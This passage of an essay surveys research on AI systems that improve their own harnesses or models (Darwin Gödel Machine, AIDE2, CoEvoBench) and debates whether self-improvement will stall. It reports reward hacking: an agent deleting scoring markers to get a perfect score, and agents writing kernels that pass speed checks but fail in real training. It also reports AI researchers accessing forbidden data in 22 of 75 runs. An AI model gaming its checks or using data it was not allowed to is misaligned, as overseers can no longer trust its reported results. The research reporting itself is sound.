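In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design called the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. The machine does its ordinary work while a second part searches for proofs. It can rewrite any of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that

expected reward if it makes the change now > expected reward if it keeps its present code and goes on searching

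The right-hand side includes the chance of finding an even better change later, so the machine can't accept a small gain that would block a larger one. If its assumptions about the world are true, every change it makes is worth making.

Nobody has built a Gödel machine that improves itself at a practical task. CompCert's proof covers only correctness, but a Gödel machine has to prove that a change is beneficial, which depends on the hardware, the tasks it will face and what else it might have done with the time. For an agent built on a language model, a useful change might be an extra sentence in the instructions it gives the model. Proving that the sentence helps would require a mathematical description of the tasks and of how a model with billions of parameters responds to them. Language models have made proofs easier to write, but this theorem would be very hard even to state. Gödel's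 incompleteness theorem also means that any such proof system has true statements it can't prove, and some of these may be about useful changes.

### Tests instead of proofs

Later systems make a change, test it and keep it if the score rises. In 2023, Eric Zelikman and colleagues presented STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which starts with a short program called an improver. The improver prompts a language model for several better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4 the improver got better over several rounds, but with the weaker GPT-3.5 it got worse. The language model never changed, so the researchers did not consider this full recursive self-improvement.

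The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to a whole coding agent. The agent reads records of tasks it has failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The new agent is then tested, and if it can still edit code, it joins an archive of earlier agents. The next round can start from any agent in the archive, but those with higher scores are more likely to be chosen. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from changes to its harness, the code that controls the model's tools, memory and search. One change gave the agent better tools for editing files.

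Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so the improving program never improved, and the score reached about 39%. By those figures, a fixed improver achieves 19 of the 30 points, and using the improved agents to make the changes adds another 11. This is the best sign so far that better agents make better improvements, but search runs vary a lot, so the 11 points are only a rough estimate. The other version had no archive and always built on the latest agent, and it reached only about 23%. Some of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so a search that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have missed it.

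Zhang and colleagues saw the same trick that Lenat had caught. In a side experiment, they wanted to stop the agent from claiming to have used tools when it hadn't. Their scoring program looked for special markers in the agent's records, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is good at fixing bugs will also be good at improving an agent, because both are programming. Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues tested this assumption for their Huxley-Gödel Machine and found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be. Their system therefore scores an agent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 40% of its tasks and its three children solve 38%, 39% and 37%. Agent B solves only 35%, but its two children solve 42% and 45%. Ranked by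 their own scores, A comes first. If all the agents attempted the same number of tasks, the pooled scores are 38.5% for A and 40.7% for B, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine would rank B first.

The difference matters for forecasts, because a rising benchmark score doesn't show that the agents are getting better at improving agents.

### AIDE2's two loops

In September 2026 the company Weco AI reported the most thorough experiment of this kind. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE2, which runs one loop inside another.

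In the inner loop, a research agent gets a program and a score to raise. The task might be to train a more accurate model, find better solutions to a scheduling puzzle or improve another agent's harness. The agent tries one change after another until it has spent a fixed amount of money, then submits one solution. The system grades that solution on data the agent never saw. The agent's own grade is the average of its solutions' grades over all the tasks.

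In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and rewrites the best one. If the new version gets a higher grade, the second agent rewrites that version next. Every research agent has the same budget, so a higher grade has to come from spending the money better.

Testing a rewrite costs far more than proposing it, so the team used a cheap model, Gemini 3 Flash, for the inner loop and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 for the outer loop.

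The search ran for eight days without human help and accepted seven of its 99 proposals, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's own production agent, developed over two years, scored 0.749. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the scores visible to the agents, so a search that relied on those scores instead of the private data would have accepted them.

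Seven accepted changes may look like steady progress, but luck alone produces a similar number. Suppose 100 agents had random, unrelated grades. The second agent would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best so far a third of the time, and so on, which gives

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

new records on average. Two further runs of AIDE2 accepted two and four rewrites, so the three runs averaged 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites therefore can't show that later ones built on earlier ones. Better evidence comes from testing the agents on new tasks.

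### What changed in the agent

The starting agent was deliberately simple. It always worked on its highest-scoring solution, and it put the full history of its attempts into almost every request to the language model. Some runs ended early because these requests grew too long for the model.

The final agent sends short summaries instead. By the end of a run, its requests were about 7 times shorter than the original agent's on one benchmark and 40 to 50 times shorter on three others. Shorter requests cost less, so the agent can make more attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have been crashing, it also adds a few recent error messages to the request.

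It also divides its attempts among five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites. For most steps it uses a standard formula called UCB1, which picks the strategy with the highest value of

average score + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of attempts so far and n is how many of them used that strategy. Suppose one strategy has had 15 attempts averaging 0.70, and another has had 5 averaging 0.50. With N = 20, the first gets 0.70 + 0.63 = 1.33 and the second gets 0.50 + 1.09 = 1.59, so the agent tries the second. As that strategy uses up attempts, its bonus shrinks, and the agent returns to the first unless the scores improve. Every five steps the agent also takes its best solution so far and continues it with a different strategy.

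One rule in the new code was supposed to keep the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the runs and found that it had never changed a choice. Another change repaired a scoring script that had crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a good sign because the system fixed a broken test instead of exploiting it. The repair may also have raised the agent's grade on that task without making it a better researcher.

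### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

Srikanth and colleagues tried the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Weco's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
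| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The improvement over the starting agent is clear on the first three benchmarks and very large on the fourth, although the fourth was a single task with three attempts per agent. The improvement over Weco's own agent is less clear. The final agent is well ahead on ALE-Bench, but Weco's agent did no better there than the simple starting agent, so it was a weak baseline. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the difference between the two is within the margin of error.

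Most of the gain came early. By step 47, the agents had made 70% of their eventual gain on ALE-Bench and 96% on FML-Bench. On the other two benchmarks, the agent from step 47 scored slightly higher than the final one.

A better harness can sometimes make up for a weaker model. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the starting one. On MLE-Bench, however, the final harness made no clear difference to Fable 5's score.

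The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, although the search never scored them on it. Srikanth and colleagues had them write kernels, scored each kernel on its speed in isolation, and then used it to train a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if a speed-up of more than 2% in isolation shrank by over half in real training, or if the kernel crashed there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% at the end, compared with 39% for Weco's agent. The fall from 55% is more convincing than the gap between 39% and 32%, which is only three of the 38 cases. One possible cause is a sentence that the final agent adds to every request for code, reminding the model that private tests will decide the score, but the researchers didn't test which change was responsible.

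### Does a better agent make better agents?

In the main run, the improved agents worked only on the test tasks. Weco's agent wrote all 99 rewrites, so the program doing the improving never changed. The kind of feedback that k measures requires the new agent to take over the rewriting and do it better.

Srikanth and colleagues tried this in what they call the ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 and had it improved for 50 more steps, in three runs by Weco's own agent and three by the step-47 agent itself. The final grades averaged 0.782 for Weco's agent and 0.780 for the step-47 agent. The step-47 agent reached roughly its final level after 20 steps, compared with 40 for Weco's, but with three runs each this difference could easily be chance, and the team calls the result inconclusive.

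A clear answer would require many runs. Suppose final grades vary by 0.01 from run to run, and one agent is 0.005 better than the other. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the team would need about 63 runs with each agent. At the speed of the main run, each 50-step run would take about four days, so all 126 would take about 500 days on the same equipment.

The test also compares the agent from step 47 with one it didn't descend from. A better test of feedback would compare it with its own ancestor, the simple starting agent. If the ancestor did just as well in the outer loop, the five accepted improvements would have added nothing to the agent's ability to improve agents. The reduced version of the Darwin Gödel Machine provided roughly that comparison, and the ancestor did worse.

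### When agents can also train the model

AIDE2 changes only the harness. The other part of an agent is its language model, whose abilities are stored in weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can improve the harness and the model together.

Five leading models each acted as a researcher, with 24 hours, four Nvidia H20 chips and a small open model with a basic harness. The small model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it scored close to zero on the tasks, which ranged from software repair to using phone-style apps. Each researcher could rewrite the harness, train the small model or both. It could check its candidates on a selection set, which returned only scores, and a separate test set decided the final result.

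The best researcher, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, closed 83% of the gap between the starting system and a reference system that used the small model's official instruction-trained version and a good harness. Claude Opus 5 closed 64%, and the other three closed less than a third.

In runs that improved the system, the first candidate to reach the selection set typically achieved about three quarters of the total gain. That first gain was the largest in 25 of the 28 such runs that passed an audit for cheating. In runs with five or more candidates, the share of candidates that set a new best fell by more than half from the first half of the remaining work to the second.

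Some of that decline is expected, since new records become rarer even in a random series. Xiao and colleagues checked this by shuffling the order of the candidates. Candidates in the first half set more records than in the shuffled runs, but later candidates didn't. The researchers were learning from early results, but apparently stopped learning later on.

### Harness changes against weight changes

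The harness accounted for most of the gain in four of the five sets of tasks. The table shows average test scores, in percent, for the 53 systems that passed the audit. The last column shows scores for the researchers' harness with the official instruction-trained version of the small model.

| Tasks | Start | New harness | New harness and training | New harness, official model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
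| Software repair | 0.4 | 12.8 | 18.8 | 24.9 |
| Terminal commands | 2.5 | 16.3 | 17.6 | 33.4 |
| Using apps | 0.0 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 47.5 |
| Telecom customer service | 0.6 | 43.5 | 45.1 | 78.3 |
| Using tools with memory | 1.8 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 9.7 |

The last column shows that better training could have gained much more in the first four rows. All the researchers trained the model to imitate examples. The rules also allowed reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at the task, but none of them used it.

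Changing one part can also make the other less effective. In one run on the apps tasks, GPT-6 Astra trained the model and raised its score on the selection set from 30 to 35 out of 51. It then improved the harness. With the new harness, the untrained model solved 38 tasks and the trained one only 34, because the training examples had come from the old harness. Training again on new examples raised the score to 42. The same system solved only 22 out of 51 tasks on the final test, which was not used to select it.

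AIDE2 avoids this dependence by leaving the weights unchanged. Gains from training and from improving the harness don't simply add up, because an improvement to the harness can cancel an earlier gain from training.

The models that did better as researchers trained less. GPT-6 Astra started 2.0 training jobs per run on average, and Kimi K3, which came last, started 6.9. Xiao and colleagues compared Astra's decisions with those of Qwen3.8-max, one of the weaker models. When training didn't help, Astra dropped it and worked on the harness. Qwen3.8-max attributed the failure to a lack of data, generated more and trained again. It also evaluated its candidates on the tasks it had trained them on, so it couldn't tell whether they had learned or only memorized those tasks.

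The audit found that researchers had accessed forbidden data in 22 of the 75 runs. Twenty of these came from the three weaker researchers, two from Claude Opus 5 and none from GPT-6 Astra. For all 22 runs, Xiao and colleagues discarded the trained weights and scored only the harness.

### Can both studies be right?

Srikanth and colleagues report "a sustained trend of improvements" for AIDE2, while Xiao and colleagues report one big jump followed by very little further improvement. The results are more alike than these descriptions suggest, because AIDE2 also made most of its progress on new tasks in the first half of its run.

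The number of attempts explains part of the difference. The longest CoEvoBench run that Xiao and colleagues describe had 16 candidates. AIDE2 ran for eight days, which left time for long stretches without an improvement. If it had stopped after 16 proposals, it would have found the improvements at steps 2 and 6 but missed the third, at step 28.

The two studies also count improvements differently. AIDE2 graded each rewrite separately, except for buggy ones. A CoEvoBench researcher could edit the harness many times before sending its first candidate to the selection set, so the first jump may contain several improvements that AIDE2 would have counted separately. A starting score near zero makes that jump larger still, because a basic repair, such as getting the model to write commands in the right format, can make many tasks solvable at once.

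Running both systems from equally strong starting points for the same number of graded candidates would settle much of this. CoEvoBench would need about eight days, and Weco would have to start AIDE2 from its production agent instead of the simplified one. Testing every accepted agent on new tasks, not just the agents from steps 47 and 85, would show how quickly the gains shrink.

### The parts that stay fixed

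None of these systems improves every part of itself. The table lists what each one can change and what it can't.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Concepts, heuristics and most of its own code | A small protected part, and Lenat's regular reviews |
| STOP | The improver program | The language model and the scoring |
| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | The agent's harness, including the code that makes the next change | The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing which agent to build on |
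| AIDE2, main run | The research agent's harness | Both language models, the agent that writes the changes, the tasks and the budgets |
| AIDE2, ignition test | The same harness, with an improved agent writing the changes | Both language models, the tasks and the budgets; the improved agent in the outer loop isn't updated during the run |
| CoEvoBench | A small model's weights and its harness | The researcher, the tests and the computing budget |

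Every system that uses a language model to propose changes keeps that model fixed. CoEvoBench comes closest to changing it, because its researchers train a model, but that model never takes over the research. It would be a poor replacement, since even after training it fixed fewer than one in five of the software bugs on average.

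## Are compilers and code optimizers good evidence about self-modifying AI?

A compiler that compiles itself stops gaining speed after one step. Ten runs of Magpie found the same three edits to GPengine, and AIDE2 made most of its progress on new tasks in the first half of its search. From cases like these, it is tempting to conclude that AI systems that modify themselves will stall too. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

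1. Programs that worked on themselves, or on programs of their own kind, soon stopped improving.
2. AI systems that modify themselves resemble those programs in the respects that made them stop.
3. So AI systems that modify themselves will probably soon stop improving as well.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang used the compiler in this way in his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* explains that the essay was a reply to fears of an "intelligence explosion", in which programs endlessly design better versions of themselves. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines.

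The first premise is true of compilers but much less certain for other programs. The second is wrong about the compiler's main limit and partly right about some of its other limits. The record is therefore a poor guide to whether self-modifying AI will stall, but a better guide to what will slow it down.

### Did the older programs stall?

GCC finishes a fixed job when it compiles itself, so another build would be pointless even if engineers could still find many better translation rules. GPengine is a better example of running out of improvements, since Magpie, the program that edited it, found three useful edits and no fourth in about a million patches. But Magpie was a separate program and gained nothing from those edits.

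EURISKO worked on itself, but its record ends when Lenat moved to another project. AIDE2's ignition test was inconclusive, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did better when improved agents made the changes. None of these programs got better at improving itself for many rounds and then measurably stopped. Most of the support for the first premise comes from programs whose improvements never fed back into the search.

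### One bond is not compound interest

Yudkowsky used the compiler example 13 years before Chiang but drew a different lesson. An optimizing compiler must not change what a program does, so it can't make itself better at optimizing. Yudkowsky therefore considered it weak evidence about a system that can improve its own skill.

*Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky's blog post from December 2008, compares the compiler to someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single bond that pays $500 a year. Total earnings after t years rise from $100,000 × t to $100,500 × t, which is still a straight line. Someone who instead holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% interest, and reinvests 80% of the interest, has after t years

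$100,000 × 1.04ᵗ

This comes to about $219,000 after 20 years and $711,000 after 50.

To tell the two cases apart, Yudkowsky imagines someone unexpectedly receiving $10,000. A person who buys one $100 bond every year, whatever happens, will see no lasting change in the growth of their earnings. A person who invests half of any windfall will earn an extra $250 a year at 5%, and can invest part of that too. GCC fails this test because a copy that ran ten times as fast would shorten its developers' wait for builds, but they would still have to think of the next translation rule themselves.

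Yudkowsky thought chip design in 2008 was a weak loop as well. Intel's engineers designed computers with computers, but he guessed that giving them machines from ten years earlier or later would change the doubling time from 18 months to perhaps 19 or 17. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 machine. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would use clusters of old machines, but neither had measurements.

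The result changes completely if the researchers are themselves software running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes nine because everyone now thinks twice as fast, and the one after that takes four and a half. Even if the doublings continued without end, the whole series, including these three, would take only 36 months. If t is calendar time and y is the time the researchers experience, the equation is

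dy/dt = eʸ

and its solution, y = −ln(C − t), becomes infinite at the date C. Physical limits would intervene first, and Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic. The researchers make discoveries at the same rate per year of thinking in both cases. Only the second has runaway growth, because there the faster chips also speed up the thinking.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments that feeding results back doesn't guarantee growth. If the research produces nothing for a while, there is nothing to feed back, and the process can stay stuck for a very long time.

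### Hanson's point about tools

The post was part of a long argument with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson mainly objected that loops of improvement are ordinary. Companies use tools to make better tools, and sometimes a group of tools improves together very quickly, but these bursts usually end soon. He counted at most three in human history that were large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

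Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s, and the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson thought knowing more about modern software wouldn't have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

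Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. His argument amounts to Amdahl's law applied to research. Suppose Engelbart expected a word processor to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing goes into dealing with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because cutting and pasting doesn't help anyone think of a good argument. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up the total by 0.5%.

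Hanson also complained that "recursive" was being used in two senses. If the word means that growth accelerates, nobody knows yet whether a given AI system will be recursive. If it means a loop in which each factor helps the next, many such loops don't accelerate. Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out items that even the simplest growth models include.

Hanson's examples support the first premise better than compilers do. Engelbart's text editor could help write the next text editor, so the loop existed, but it didn't take off. In all of Hanson's examples, though, people did the hard thinking. If Yudkowsky is right about why Engelbart's loop was weak, the loop should get stronger as machines take over more of that thinking.

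Recent experience with programming fits both views. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. Writing code turned out to be only part of the job, as typing was for Engelbart. Narayanan expects the same in research once AI can do every task that people can specify, because people will still do the work between those tasks.

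### Freedom to change what the program does

The first difference between a compiler and an AI system is what each is supposed to do. GCC has to preserve the behavior of the programs it compiles, including itself, whereas AI developers want the next version of a system to behave differently, and in particular to be better at finding ways to improve the system. The proof that GCC reaches a fixed point depends on rules that stay the same from one build to the next. A system that is improving its own rules doesn't meet that condition, so the result doesn't carry over to AI.

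This freedom makes checking harder. GCC's developers can compare stage 2 with stage 3 byte by byte because the two should be identical, but a change to an AI system may improve one skill and damage another. Yampolskiy asks how to rank two systems if one is better at chess and the other at poker.

The method of proposing changes also differs. Engineers write a compiler's rules, and Magpie generated random edits the same way from its first run to its last. A newly trained model can propose changes that the old one would not have, so AI development can avoid running out of improvements as Magpie did, but only if the improvements reach the model that proposes the changes. AIDE2 and CoEvoBench both kept that model fixed, so in this respect they were closer to Magpie than to an AI company.

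A compiler that optimizes its own code is also a misleading model of how AI might improve itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that recursive improvement can run through AI agents, people, automatic evaluators and computers, without a single AI rewriting itself, provided that each cycle adds to the ability to make further improvements. It also warns that improving one component may not improve the research ability of the whole system.

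### How good is the improver?

The older tools knew very little about the programs they edited. EURISKO followed simple rules, and Yudkowsky blamed its decline on a lack of insight, meaning abstract knowledge that lets a searcher skip most of the possibilities. Language models have learned from much published research and can write proofs and whole compilers. This large difference weakens the case for expecting a stall.

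How much it weakens the case depends on whether a better AI is also a proportionately better designer of AI. The philosopher David Chalmers made this assumption explicit. If each AI can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, the latest AI after 50 generations is about 117 times as capable as the first. If each gain is instead half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%), the total gain never exceeds about 21%. The first step is the same in both cases, so we can't tell them apart from one successful round of self-improvement.

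Chalmers also raised the possibility that the abilities people know how to increase do not include the ability to design better AI. The Huxley-Gödel Machine provides some evidence for this, since an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants did.

Yampolskiy worries that a system may become harder to understand faster than it becomes more intelligent. A squirrel can't work out how its own brain works, and an AI that understands itself at first might lose that ability as it grows. The worry applies mainly to systems that need to understand a change before they make it. AI developers already improve models that nobody fully understands, by training them differently and testing the results.

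### More chips, new weights

Giving a conventional compiler a hundred times as much computing power doesn't improve its translations, but language models improve when developers use more computing power to train them. An AI company can use its revenue to buy more chips, so AI progress could continue for years after a compiler would have stopped improving.

Yampolskiy wouldn't count buying more memory as recursive self-improvement, because it doesn't make a system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to design a better kind of memory. This distinction matters for reading charts of AI progress, because a rising line may reflect more spending rather than systems getting better at improving themselves.

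The need for computing power can also slow self-improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go from human level to far beyond it, says that the resources needed to sustain self-improvement may grow explosively. Making better chips takes factories and physical work, which software can speed up only so far.

Developers can also improve an AI model's weights, and better data or training methods can add skills that no code optimizer could. But testing an idea for a leading AI model may take a large training run, while GCC's developers can rebuild and test their compiler in about an hour. AI developers save money by testing on small models first, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, though that model was still far smaller than a commercial one.

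So the weights are a source of improvement that compilers lack, but one that costs much more per attempt.

### No stopwatch for research

Of the differences between code optimizers and self-modifying AI, the difficulty of evaluating changes gives the most reason to expect AI's gains to stall. Most of the evidence comes from code that can be tested and timed, and even there, noise, layout effects and reward hacking misled many searches. An AI system trying to improve its own research ability has to judge whether a research idea was good, which may take months to become clear.

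In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and announced a research organization that will track progress toward it. They argue that most existing evaluations of it use tasks with easily verified answers. In their own first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written.

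If Kapoor and colleagues are right, the record of code optimizers may be too optimistic a guide to AI research. Automatic improvement should work best on kernels and compilers, and gains there still flattened. AI systems could keep getting better at coding while their ability to choose good research questions lags.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a similar gap in data from inside AI companies. One common measure of a model's ability is the length of task it can complete with 80% success, based on how long the task would take a person. Estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than the benchmarks, so a system that chose its own improvements by benchmark score could get better at benchmarks without getting much better at real work.

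Yampolskiy adds that nobody knows how to test intelligence well above the tester's own. Errors too small to affect today's scores could also build up over many generations, until they damage the system or its ability to judge its successors.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI's progress in verifiable fields to carry over to AI research. He predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Some parts of AI research are verifiable, such as whether a new training method reaches the same quality with less computing. People disagree about how much of the rest depends on judgment, and whether an AI that becomes skilled at the verifiable parts would also gain that judgment.

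### Proofs that self-improvement can't work

Some of the limits Yampolskiy collects are mathematical and don't depend on comparison with compilers. If they ruled out self-improving AI, the record of older tools would hardly matter.

One argument is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The original program did the rewriting, so it could solve the problem after all, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only because it counts anything a program could do after rewriting itself as something it can already do. By the same reasoning, a child who will one day learn algebra can already solve equations. The proof doesn't help forecasters, who want to know how long the rewriting takes and what it costs.

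Matt Mahoney, a data-compression researcher, described another limit, which applies when a program writes its successor, which writes the next one, and so on, with no information from outside. Anyone who has the first program and the number n can recreate the nth program by running the series, and writing down n takes about log₂ n bits. The nth program therefore contains at most that many bits of information beyond the first, plus a small constant. After a million generations, this comes to about 20 bits.

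The proof is correct, but it applies only to closed systems, and AI developers keep adding new data and experimental results. A system can also gain ability without gaining information in this sense. AlphaZero started with little more than the rules of chess and became far better than any person by playing against itself. The rules and the training program take up little space, and nearly all the skill came from computation.

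### Friction without a fixed point

*Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, makes a more practical case for slow progress. Lambert accepts that AI models already help to build their successors. Runaway progress would require that the models can keep improving themselves, that each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction to break these conditions and keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

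One source of friction is that agents work best with a single score, such as how well a model predicts text, and a better score doesn't guarantee a model that people find more useful. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1% to 3% of performance without harming the model elsewhere. Something similar happened in CoEvoBench, where a trained model did worse with a new harness.

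Using many agents at once is also difficult. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to come up with the same ideas. Suppose agents can do 80% of a project and a person has to do the remaining 20%. By Amdahl's law, ten agents make the project at most 3.6 times as fast, a hundred make it at most 4.8 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than five times as fast.

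Amdahl's law applies as fully to research as to programs, but the maximum speedup can change. If a better model took over most of the person's work and left them only 2% of the project, the maximum would rise from fivefold to 50-fold. Lambert's forecast therefore depends on people remaining the bottleneck. Lambert gives a reason to think they will, at least for large experiments. Companies argue over who gets expensive computing, and their leaders are unlikely to let AI models use billions of dollars' worth of it on their own.

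As with compilers and code optimizers, the gains from any one approach to AI tend to be largest early on. A new approach can start the process again, as new chips did for StereoCamera and a redesign did for Racket. Lambert describes AI progress this way, with one jump from larger models in 2023 and another from models that reason at length by 2025. Each approach should level off in time, and Lambert doubts that AI systems will discover the next one themselves.

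By October, Lambert expected models to become superhuman at engineering large computer systems within a few years. Lambert (2026) argues in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* that this will make experiments much easier to run but won't make the models very different in kind.

Some newer evidence counts against the view that gains from AI self-improvement have already run out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied AI development at Anthropic and found progress running at about twice its earlier rate, with no strong diminishing returns so far. A year of faster progress can't rule out a later plateau.

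### What would the record look like otherwise?

Compilers such as GCC, superoptimizers and EURISKO all stalled, but this does not help us choose between two theories of self-improving AI. The first is that self-improvement takes off once an AI system is as good at research as a skilled person. If that is true, these programs would have stalled because none of them came close to that level. The second is that self-improvement never takes off at any level, in which case they would have stalled too.

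Yampolskiy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued that machines that build other machines have a critical size. Below it, each generation is simpler than the last, and above it the process can become explosive. Nobody knows whether AI research has a similar threshold or where it would be. Agents such as those in AIDE2 and CoEvoBench are much closer to human skill than any older tool, so their results are better evidence on this question, even though the experiments are few and short.

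The published record is also biased. Researchers rarely publish a tool that gained nothing, so typical attempts have probably gone worse than the published ones. But researchers also tend to stop once they have a publishable result, so there are few measurements of what another year of searching would have gained.

Yudkowsky's windfall test could produce better evidence. A company could give some of its researchers the newest model and others a model from a year earlier, then compare how much progress each group makes. *From AGI to ASI* goes further and suggests looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use the early part of a curve to predict where it will level off. Such predictions would need testing on many complete runs, because an early curve can mislead badly. It would have done so for the image-processing program in *Lessons Learned*, which made little progress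 for three versions before its big jump.

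## How strong is the feedback in AI development so far?

Forecasters usually use a growth model to reduce this question to one number, the returns ratio r. AI research that no longer needs people speeds up over time if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and much of the dispute is about how far research depends on computing power. AI companies have also begun to publish figures on how much their models help them. These figures show AI doing more and more of the work, but none measures r.

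### Two exponents

Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing a system needs to reach a given standard. If researchers halve the computing needed, A doubles. Let E be research effort, such as the number of researchers. The model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe whole economies, is

growth rate of A = constant × E^a × A^(−b)

The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. With a = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

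While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, E depends on A, because software that needs half the computing lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(a − b)

Progress speeds up if a is larger than b, that is, if r = a/b is above 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.75, r is 0.8, and each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.15), a cut of about 10%. After ten doublings, the growth rate is about a third of its starting value. If b is 0.5 instead, r is 1.2, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, a rise of about 7%. After ten doublings, it is twice its starting value.

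When r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. This differs from Yudkowsky's compiler, where a feedback gain below 1 imposed a ceiling. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, gives an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and doublings keep getting faster until they reach physical limits. Forethought ignores duplicated work in this example, which amounts to setting a = 1.

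### Estimates from chess engines and other software

Nobody has fully automated AI research yet, so estimates of r come from research that people did. There is a shortcut if effort and software both grow at steady rates. The growth rate of A can stay constant only if the rise in E exactly offsets the rise in difficulty, and this happens when

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of E

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared this shortcut with more careful methods. Its best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes by playing huge numbers of games. The researchers converted Stockfish's gains in playing strength into equivalent gains in speed, and measured effort by the number of tests per day.

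Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 2.4. A statistical fit to 255 data points gives 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut is misleading here because progress wasn't steady. In 2020 the developers added a small neural network to judge positions, which produced one large jump in efficiency.

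For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They measured effort by counting the people who had published on the subject. To estimate r, they started from a very wide range of possible values and narrowed it using that average rate.

| Field | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
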